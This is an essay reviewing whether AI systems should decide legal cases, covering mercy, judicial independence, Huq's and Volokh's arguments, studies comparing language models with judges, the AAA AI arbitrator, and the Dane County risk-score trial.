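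Mercy raises a separate problem. In a lecture summarised in UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez distinguished justice, which concerns what people deserve, from mercy, which is undeserved by definition. Legal rules can't fully explain mercy. A machine that applies rules, whether written by programmers or learned from old cases, might therefore produce sentences that are just but never merciful. The summary describes mercy as "far harder to automate", whereas Henderson and Brennan-Marquez had earlier called it impossible to automate even in principle.

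The stronger claim depends on what mercy is. *Mercy in Context*, an article in the Texas Law Review, draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who compares the merciful judge to the reader of a novel. Such a judge considers the defendant's whole life, including its hardships, while criminal law is mostly concerned with single acts and states of mind. A language model can already turn a case file into a sympathetic life story and suggest a shorter sentence. Anyone who denies that this is mercy has to say that mercy is a choice to hold back, made by someone with the power to punish. That view is coherent, but a defendant who gets the same two years off either way may not care about the difference.

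The best objection is that mercy is unfair to those who don't receive it. A judge may find it easier to imagine the life of a defendant who resembles her own son. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, lists mercy among the values that matter even though we don't think we have a right to them. If so, no defendant is owed mercy, and the most he can claim is a judge capable of it. A legal system could meet that claim without leaving the whole sentence to the judge. Software could calculate a sentence that the judge could lower but not raise. A defendant's sentence would still depend on which judge he drew, but it would never exceed the calculated one.

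### Freedom from outside direction

International human rights law entitles people to an independent and impartial tribunal. Independence means that no minister, party or employer can tell the judge how to decide the case. The public can check this only if it knows who decided and can ask whether she had a stake in the outcome or was pressured by the government. A machine's output depends on the people who chose its training data, cut-offs and system prompt. The parties usually don't know the names of these people, who lack a judge's protection against dismissal. If the machine decides the case, these people have directed the result from outside the court.

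However, judges already take direction from outside, through sentencing laws passed by parliaments and guidelines issued by commissions. Few people think this destroys their independence, because the rules are general and public. Software also can't take a bribe or hope for promotion. But a statute is debated and takes effect on a known date, while a developer can change a system prompt overnight without telling anyone. That change can affect every case of a given type in the country, whereas corrupting a judge affects only the cases she hears.

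A court could meet much of this objection by writing its own software, publishing the settings and freezing them. Until courts do that, the argument also applies to decision aids. If the vendor raised the cut-off for "high" from 30% to 40%, the burglary defendant, at 35%, would no longer be labelled "high", even though nothing about him had changed and the same judge still signed the order.

### Huq's reply

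The best-known sceptic of this view is the American law professor Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He notes that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has embraced such a right and that American law is moving the same way, but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right, finds each inadequate, and argues that people should instead insist on better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

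Huq proposes that when the state does use machines, people should have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A risk score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, of every 100 defendants given a 35% risk of missing court, about 35 should miss it. Huq's proposed right also covers due process, privacy and equality.

His reply is strongest where a wrong guess does great harm. A man jailed for four months because a judge misread him gets little comfort from knowing that a human made the mistake. Chen and colleagues quote Huq's view that judicial discretion "has had dismaying and socially destructive effects".

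Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against concluding too quickly from people's flaws that machines would decide better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to replace judges simply because judges are biased, but it is less effective against Huq, who asks for evidence that the machine's decision is good. The harder problem for Huq is that testing a machine's decisions requires a standard of success, which nobody has for some rulings.

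Someone can doubt the right to a human decision without supporting machine judges. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed in all its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and wants the law to protect people's agency by means other than a human in the loop.

### A parking fine, a custody dispute and a prison sentence

Huq's approach works well for a driver who contests a parking fine because a tree hid the sign. A city could take a thousand old disputes, have inspectors establish where the car and the sign were, and count how often the software decided correctly. Few drivers would pay much more, or wait much longer, to have an equal decide. A driver who stopped because his passenger was having a seizure may need mercy, or at least an exception, and a right to take the case to a person would provide that. The argument from independence is the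 hardest to dismiss, because the city collects the fines and would in effect be judging its own case, even over a small sum, if it also configured the software.

When two parents separate and both want their daughter to live with them, there is no record of correct decisions of the kind Huq needs to test against. If the girl lives with her father and is unhappy at fifteen, nobody can observe how she would have fared with her mother. Software could predict some outcomes, such as missed school days, but someone must still decide how much school attendance matters compared with living near her grandparents. The argument that a ruling needs reasons someone holds is strongest here, because both parents have to live with the ruling for years and may return to court to change it. The argument from mercy is much weaker, because leniency towards the father reduces the mother's time with her daughter,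 and the judge is supposed to be deciding what is best for the child.

Deciding a prison sentence involves prediction and moral judgment. A tested score may well predict whether a burglar will offend again better than the judge's intuition, and Huq is right to ask why the defendant should have to accept the worse estimate. But how much punishment the burglary deserves is a moral question, which reoffending data can't settle. A researcher could check whether software treats similar burglars alike, but software that gave each of them ten years would pass that test even if ten years was too harsh. The defendant can most plausibly demand a human judge for this moral question, someone who could be in his place, can show mercy and will answer for the length of the sentence.

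Huq and his critics therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Huq is persuasive about facts and predictions that someone can later check, while his critics are persuasive about the choice of what to value and who may make it for someone else. A custody ruling or a criminal sentence requires both a prediction and a choice about values, so a judge could use a tested tool for the prediction and still have most of the decision left to make.

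### Whether people think AI judges are fair

Part of the argument is about how it feels to be judged by a machine, which experiments can partly test. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with American adults recruited online, in September 2020 and March 2021. In the first, 1,710 people each read one story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter, and in every version he lost.

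The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. In the hearings before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

| | First experiment (refund, bail, sentencing) | Second experiment (bail only) |
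|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Traceable decision instead of opaque | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair than a human judge, by about half a point. But a hearing also raised the algorithm's rating, and the second experiment, which was large enough to look for a difference, found no clear sign that a hearing helped the algorithm less than it helped the human. Holding a hearing and reaching a traceable decision together added 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap, so participants rated an algorithm that did both about as fair as a human who did neither. This comparison is generous to the algorithm, since participants still rated a human judge who did both as fairer.

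The researchers also examined what explained the gap in the bail case. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The belief that the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for only 12.0%, and the feeling that he had a voice for 2.0%. These results weaken the claim that the public mainly wants an understanding judge, and the researchers infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as machines become demonstrably more accurate. But the percentages depend on statistical assumptions that the researchers call strong and impossible to verify, and they leave roughly 29% of the gap unexplained, some of which could be a plain preference for a human being.

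They also report that the gap did not differ reliably between the three stories, with estimates of 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing. The increase could be due to chance, but the first experiment was too small to rule out that people object more to a machine when prison is at stake. The kind of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was human. Participants rated the algorithm that sentenced John about 4.4 and the human who refused his refund about 3.6.

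The participants were judging a stranger's case on paper, before chatbots were widely used. Someone who has just lost his own bail hearing may feel differently. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can also reply that a procedure may be wrong even if most people accept it. The results are stronger evidence against the practical argument that the public would never accept AI judges.

Neither experiment tested decision aids, but Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study by the law professor Ric Simmons, who found that people are also sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. A judge may therefore lose some public trust when she discloses that she consulted an algorithm's score, even if she makes the decision herself.

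### What the law forbids

France adopted a version of the rule in 1978. The current version, Article 47 of the French data protection act, covers court decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour. Courts may not base these decisions on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The article restricts other decisions with legal effects only if automated processing is their *sole* basis, a qualifier that the rule for courts does not contain.

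The French rule therefore covers some decision aids as well as some automated decisions. A French judge who jailed the burglary defendant because of his risk score would probably break the rule even if she signed the order herself. If she read the score and then decided on other grounds, whether she broke it would depend on what counts as a "basis", and an outsider would struggle to prove her actual reasons. The rule doesn't stop her from using AI to search case law or summarise a file, because neither task evaluates anyone's personality. It also wouldn't stop software from deciding whether a tree hid a parking sign.

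China's Supreme People's Court instead forbids automated decisions but encourages decision aids. Its December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts says that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. The output of AI tools may serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Users may also decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also tells courts to build AI into much more of their work, and the Shenzhen system shows how far that can go. A judge who followed an AI draft in every case would comply as long as she formally made the decision.

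In her 2025 report to the General Assembly on AI in judicial systems, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that AI should not replace human judges and connects this to the right to an independent tribunal. She is also concerned about decision aids, because a tool that a ministry or company controls can weaken a court's independence even when a judge still signs every ruling. She does not ask for a ban on these aids, but wants courts to weigh the risks before adopting one. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, and their reports don't bind governments.

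## The view that machines could decide some cases

Lawmakers and courts can change the rules that restrict machine judging, and some legal scholars think they should once a machine proves good enough. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Volokh (2019) makes the best-known case for this. He accepts that the US Constitution assumes human judges and that machine judges would generally require an amendment. But he thinks the country should be open to one if the machine's rulings are at least as good as a judge's, even if their only advantage is that they are much cheaper.

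### Volokh's test

Volokh cares about a judge's output, not the method behind it. If a program reliably writes opinions that experts find sound, he doesn't mind whether it understands them. It would have to give reasons, though, because people have no other grounds for trusting it. He names his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill:

1. The program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases.
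2. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them.
3. The panel members report which opinions persuaded them.
4. The program passes if it persuades them at least as often as the average judge does.

A program that decides cases has to match only the average person it would replace. John Henry beat the steam drill, but the railway couldn't hire a whole crew of workers as good as he was. A program filling a Supreme Court seat would have to match the average serious candidate for that seat.

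Volokh defends persuasion as the standard because lawyers often disagree about the correct result and have no way to prove it, whereas each panel member knows whether an opinion won her agreement. He means actual agreement, not admiration for a clever argument. One objection is that a skilled writer can make a bad argument attractive, but Volokh expects retired judges to be good at resisting manipulation after decades of listening to lawyers.

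The same idea tells the machine how to decide. For each possible result $r$ in a case, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can, $M(r)$. It then estimates how persuasive each opinion is, $P$, and picks the result with the highest value:

$$r^{*} = \underset{r}{\arg\max}\; P(M(r))$$

In the burglary case, the program would write one opinion that excludes the stolen goods and another that admits them, then issue the one it predicted would be more persuasive.

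Disputed facts need a different test, because a persuasive opinion can still get the facts wrong. Volokh proposes giving the program and several judges recordings of testimony from cases in which the organisers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. The organisers would then count the right answers.

A program that passes the test could start by drafting opinions for judges to review. If the judges almost never had to change its drafts, Volokh would promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops reviewing every brief she writes. Because vendors can change their programs, a court would have to repeat the test after every significant update. Volokh's main practical worry is that people will hack the program or exploit its glitches.

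The panel could also miss an omitted fact, such as the burglary defendant's refusal at his door, unless its members read the record or a competing opinion mentioned it.

Volokh concedes that a program's stated reasons may not be what produced its result, but replies that the same is often true of judges. This reply doesn't answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection that a ruling, however well written, has to rest on a rationale to be valid.

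### The judges it would replace

Volokh compares the program with ordinary judges, who are inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) gives further examples. In one experiment, the numbers on rigged dice affected the sentences people proposed for identical facts. In a famous study of Israeli parole boards, the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% just after a food break and fell to nearly zero before the next one. Critics later pointed out that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers last, just before the breaks, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than it first appeared to.

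Inconsistency among judges shows that luck affects rulings, but it doesn't show which rulings are wrong. A program can also be consistently wrong. If it applies the wrong rule on a flatmate's consent, it will do so for every defendant, whereas disagreement among judges gives an appeals court a reason to look at the question.

Judges' overwork is another argument for letting machines decide some cases. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, now works on an AI arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a feature for The Verge, that McCormack's old job included reviewing complaints that judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on parts of a case. A machine would also make mistakes, but not from lack of time.

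*Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) addresses textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written. Kieffaber imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which elected people write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. Citizens can also ask the model for an advisory opinion before they act, so a shopkeeper could find out whether her sign breaks the rules before she pays for it. Few courts offer this today. Kieffaber thinks a consistent textualist has to welcome this system. The argument has little force for anyone who thinks judges should also consider a law's purpose or its unfair effects. Kieffaber also has a commercial interest, as he co-wrote *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), which promotes an automated arbitration system called Arbitrus.

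Cost may be the best argument for letting machines decide cases that would otherwise never reach a judge. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $900 deposit, and the tenant gives up because she would lose several days' pay by going to court. Without a machine's ruling she would get no ruling, so even a program slightly worse than the average judge could be an improvement. Volokh expects AI judges to make courts more accessible to poor and middle-class people in this way. But rulings would also become cheap for landlords and debt collectors, who can file thousands of claims. Some people would then have to defend themselves against weak claims that aren't worth suing over today.

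### The bail comparison

Bail decisions are useful for comparing judges with machines because they depend largely on a prediction that someone can later check. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors, including Mullainathan, released the best-known comparison in 2017 and published it in 2018. They trained an algorithm on New York City arrest records from 2008 to 2013 and asked how its choices would have compared with the judges'. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance summarizes the study in a digest titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*.

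The records show only what released defendants did, so if the algorithm would have freed a man whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. The researchers can't safely assume that he would have behaved like released men with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something she saw in the courtroom that the data don't include.

Kleinberg and his co-authors dealt with part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. That leaves 80 released, as many as under the strict judge, and the researchers know what all 80 did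 because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm made better choices about whom to jail.

This comparison can test the effect of jailing people whom judges released, but it can't show what would have happened if the court had released someone whom every judge would have jailed.

In the broader simulation that produced the headline results, letting the algorithm choose could cut crime by up to 24.7% without any increase in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% without any increase in crime. A city couldn't have both reductions in full. The main outcome counted as "crime" was a missed court date, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight.

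To get these figures, the researchers had to assume what some jailed defendants would have done if released. They tested how far their conclusions depended on this assumption, but no test can show whether it was right. They also had to decide what counts as a good result. A judge may deliberately release a risky defendant because he looks after his children, but the simulation counts the release against her if he misses court. The researchers checked some other aims too, and found that the gains could include less violent crime and smaller racial disparities.

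No court in the study used the algorithm, so the results can't show how defendants, police or judges would have reacted to it. They are good evidence that New York judges often misjudged risk, but weaker evidence of how much a city would gain by replacing those judges with the algorithm. A later field trial in Wisconsin compared a simpler risk score with judges, and its results were less favourable to the score.

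Other algorithms may have a much smaller advantage. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk score. The paper also reports a repeat of the experiment under more realistic conditions, such as not telling people after each answer whether they were right, and there the algorithms did clearly better. The original near-tie therefore probably understates what such scores can do, but a court would still have to test the score it planned to use.

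### Judges, students and GPT

Legal reasoning is harder to score than a bail prediction. To study it, Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a defendant's appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

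The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. A judge who applies the law strictly should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's personality.

GPT-4o followed precedent and was not influenced by sympathy, whereas the opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

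The experiment split 31 judges across four versions, so only about eight judges read each one, and it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent on them. Repeated runs of GPT-4o also measure only one decision-maker, and another model might have behaved differently.

Posner and Saran have since run a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, with GPT-5. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger riding with a friend is hurt in a car accident and the question is which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law on this question was a rule ("apply the law of the place where the accident happened") or a standard, which leaves more to judgment ("apply the law of the state with the closest connection"). GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer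 every time. The 61 federal judges in the comparison reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, though that difference could be due to chance.

Whether this makes GPT the better judge depends on what judges are for. Formalists think a judge should apply the law as it stands, so that people can plan around it and get the same treatment whoever hears the case. On that view, GPT-5 did the job better. Legal realists think fairness and experience have always influenced judges as well as rules, and some think the results are better for it. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner pointed to GPT's resemblance to law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

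The formalist reading is easier to defend in the war crimes case, because whether a defendant seems likeable has little to do with whether the lower court got the law right. A judge who ignores precedent without saying so also deprives the losing side of an argument it could make on appeal. But judges have improved the law by openly departing from old cases that produced unjust results, and a program that always follows precedent wouldn't do that. The experiments can't show whether a judge had good reasons to depart from the law or misread it. Posner and Saran think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have argued over for centuries.

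Posner himself doubts that AI will replace judges. He argues models learn from published opinions, which contain the official reasons for a decision but not always the real ones. He also thinks courts operate among institutions and political pressures that a machine couldn't easily reproduce. When a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Harder tests for model judges

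Posner and Saran used cases with correct answers, but *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals that had divided the judges and had no obvious answer. Five came from each of the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Models in 20 set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side before choosing a winner. There were about 24,000 trials.

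The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a better advocate had no better cases. If only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. For two advocates who meet $n$ times and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of those cases, they measured how far a judge model departed from that:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

A value of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Every judge model was persuadable to some degree. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before the most persuadable, a version of DeepSeek. Before the large commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest advocate won about 66% to 79% of the time against the weakest.

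Some of this is desirable, because a hearing is pointless if a better argument can't change the result. Suttle and Lillis also warn that a low score isn't always good, since a model may resist persuasion only because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. The experiment also doesn't include human judges, who presumably favour better advocates too. Still, the results complicate the promise of cheap justice. If the tenant writes her claim with a free chatbot and the landlord pays for a better one, a machine judge could side with the landlord because of the better software. That advantage might shrink if courts gave both sides the same drafting tool.

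The researchers also noticed that a judge model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning in favour of the other. In a real court, an appeals judge could spot that mistake. A wrong decision would be harder to spot if the model had written convincing reasons for it.

Liu tested ChatGPT 5 (Instant and Thinking), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for human-like biases. She gave each model pairs of stories that differed in one detail that shouldn't matter, aimed for ten usable answers to each story, and compared the average answers with published results for people.

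| Detail that changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks the student's iPad, instead of returning it intact (her moral character, 9-point scale) | +0.5 points | +0.5 to +1.9 points |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious, not ordinary (damages) | 3 times as high | About 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist (sentence) | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
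| The expert witness is from a state university, not Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +1.5 points | +0.1 to +0.6 points |

The models were less influenced than people by an expert's university, but mostly more likely to judge someone favorably because she had suffered a loss. Claude gave no usable answers to the last two stories. The answers also varied widely from run to run, with Gemini's damages in the discrimination case ranging from $20 million to $325 million. Such variation undermines the claim that machines are consistent, at least where the law gives no formula for the amount. Still, this is a small study by a single author at a high school, and the human figures come from other experiments and cases, so the comparison with people is rough.

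A Polish experiment came closest to Volokh's test. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates sit an exam with 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment, followed by an interview. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, in the 2025 exam. The official committee marked the models' work. The models could use retrieval to find relevant law in some set-ups.

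The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. They cited provisions incorrectly, invented material and argued poorly. The researchers had prepared with past exams and got results that looked satisfactory. They also had language models grade the answers, and those grades often differed from the committee's. A court that saved money on Volokh's test by replacing the retired judges with another model could therefore approve a program that real judges would fail.

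OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have all released newer models since these experiments. The Polish result in particular is weak evidence of whether a current model could pass, because models have quickly become better at drafting. It is less clear that newer models will be harder to sway. Earlier research found that larger models and those that reason before answering were harder to persuade, but every model that Suttle and Lillis tested still favoured the better advocate.

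### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have their dispute settled privately, outside court, by someone they choose or an organisation appoints. The American Arbitration Association has offered an "AI arbitrator" since 3 November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it handles two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. An association official quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says that it was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, and that limiting it to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

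The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure. Both parties must opt in; otherwise they get an ordinary arbitration. They submit their claims and evidence, the software summarises them, and each party checks that the summary is accurate. The software then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

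The AI arbitrator is a decision aid, despite its name. Its best feature is that the parties check the summaries. A builder, for example, will notice if the software has left out his main invoice. Courts could copy that step whenever a judge uses an AI summary. But the parties never see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the human arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after a quick look.

The American Arbitration Association's claims about savings are hard to assess because it doesn't give the number of cases behind them. Its FAQ page, dated October 2025, reports 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35% from early testing, and its *AI Arbitrator* page now advertises cost savings of 35–45%. Gandall and colleagues, who are selling Arbitrus, make much larger claims for it. They say it automates the whole process, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute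 from $100,000 to $10,000. Even if the claim is true, $10,000 is too much for a tenant to spend on recovering $900. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, lists wider access to dispute resolution among the aims of AI-assisted arbitration, but construction companies are rarely the ones who now go without a ruling.

Volokh suggests trying out AI judges in arbitration, because businesses may accept them long before the public would impose them on criminal defendants. He imagines a consumer group and a business group agreeing on test cases and acceptable results, then checking whether the program reaches them. That is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but even a very accurate arbitrator would be a weak precedent for public courts, because an arbitrator's authority comes largely from the parties' agreement. If two building firms agree to let a retired engineer or a program settle their dispute,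 neither can fairly complain afterwards that the decision-maker wasn't a judge. A burglary defendant has made no such agreement, and the state brought him to court and can lock him up, so it has to justify its choice of decision-maker even to a defendant who would have refused it.

Firms that opt in will also tend to bring disputes that suit the software, so good results in those disputes would be weak evidence of how well it would handle a custody hearing with conflicting witnesses.

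Consent can also become a formality. The AAA asks both parties to agree to an AI arbitrator, but another company could require one in the terms that customers accept with a click. If every lease in town contained such a clause, the tenant would have agreed to it only because she needed somewhere to live. Gandall and colleagues predict an "Arbitration State", in which mass private arbitration gradually outcompetes public courts.

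A public court could ask for more meaningful consent by offering machine rulings in small claims cases, with a human hearing for anyone who preferred one. People would have a real choice only if the hearing came reasonably soon. A tenant offered a program's ruling in two days or a judge's in two years would probably choose the program's, whatever she thought of it.

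## Whether risk scores change what judges decide

People disagree about whether judges stay in charge of AI tools, and how judges use risk scores is evidence on the question. Judges who stay in charge would weigh a score against the case file and override it when the file supports a different decision. If they mostly follow the score, human oversight protects defendants less than courts claim.

Judges who often override risk scores remain in charge, but a score they ignore can't reduce crime or jailing. The case for risk scores depends on judges following a score when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which is harder to do and to measure than frequent overriding.

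### What counts as influence

A score influences a case if the judge would have decided it differently without the score. Suppose a judge can either release a defendant on a promise to return or demand money first. For case $i$, let $D_i(1)$ be her decision when she sees the score and $D_i(0)$ her decision when she doesn't, with 1 for demanding money and 0 for release. The score's influence on the case is

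$$D_i(1) - D_i(0)$$

A risk score's influence on a judge's decision equals 1 if the score made her harsher, −1 if it made her more lenient, and 0 if it made no difference. She decides each case only once, so nobody can observe both her decision with the score and her decision without it. Researchers can still estimate the average influence by randomly choosing which cases come with a score and comparing decisions in the two groups.

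A high rate of agreement between judges and risk scores doesn't show that the scores influence decisions. Suppose a score recommends either release or cash bail in 100 cases, and two judges each agree with it in 70 and disagree in 30. The first judge never looks at the score, but often agrees with it because she reads the same criminal records that went into it. The second would agree in 58 cases on her own, and changes her mind in another 12 when she sees the score.

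Even agreement in 58 cases is about what chance would produce. A judge who released 75 of the 100 defendants at random would agree with the score in about 58 cases, because both the judge's decisions and the score's recommendations would mostly be for release.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), who describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe it is the first of its kind.

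The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. A second formula combines these ratings with local policy, including how much risk the county will accept, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court that costs the defendant nothing.

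A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated a score for every defendant but printed it for the hearing only if the case number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next. The decision-maker in both groups had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and whatever the lawyers said about the defendant's job, family and record.

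The research papers call the decision-makers judges, but they were court commissioners, the officials who run first hearings in the county. They could ignore the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. (In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court had likewise held that a risk score may not determine a sentence.)

The first results covered 1,891 cases. Commissioners gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without a score and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. On those figures, the score appears to have had no effect on how often commissioners gave signature bonds.

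Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, went back to a slightly updated version of the same data and compared each decision with the recommendation, including the recommendations that commissioners never saw. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
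| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, commissioners who had not seen the score agreed with it 70% of the time. *Man and machine*, the review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, mistakenly gives this as the rate at which judges followed the score when they had it. The score's influence is the difference between the two groups, which is 5.6 percentage points. The standard error is 2.0 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 10.

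The last two rows of the table show why the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. Commissioners who saw the score required cash bail more often when the score recommended it and less often when it didn't, and the two shifts roughly cancelled out.

PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing in which the score may have tipped the decision. A man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and his lawyer asked for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. Scores probably have the most influence in close cases like this one, and here the score helped the defendant.

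The trial continued until the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which confirm that the score had a modest but statistically significant influence. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. The score therefore led commissioners to demand money from about 13 more of every 100 such defendants, mostly as cash bail of $500 or less.

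The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the score in those cases, so it may have influenced decisions partly through them. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study in which judges setting bail appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a high score leads a prosecutor to ask for $500, the score can affect the bail decision even if the commissioner never reads it. The trial measures this indirect effect together with the score's direct effect on the commissioner, and can't separate the two.

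### Whether the decisions got better

A commissioner can make two kinds of mistake. She can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or she can demand money from someone who would have behaved well without paying. As in the New York bail study, the court's records show only the first kind.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this that relies on the random assignment. Because chance formed the two groups, about the same share of people in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. If more of these people actually got one in the group with scores, then fewer of them faced needless bail in that group. In symbols, let $B$ be the share of all cases with needless bail and $G$ the share in which the defendant got a signature bond and behaved well, with 1 for the group with scores and 0 for the group without:

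$$B_1 - B_0 = G_0 - G_1$$

In the counts that Imai and colleagues report for new crimes, 22.4% of cases without the score ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, and 52.4% in a signature bond with no new crime. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Missed risks therefore fell by about 1.1 percentage points and needless bail by about 0.7, for a total of nearly two fewer mistakes per 100 cases. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose fuller analysis also covers missed court dates and violent crimes, found no significant change in either kind of mistake.

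The full trial didn't show any benefit either. Griffin and colleagues report that 28% of defendants committed a new crime in cases with a score and 27% in cases without. They found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

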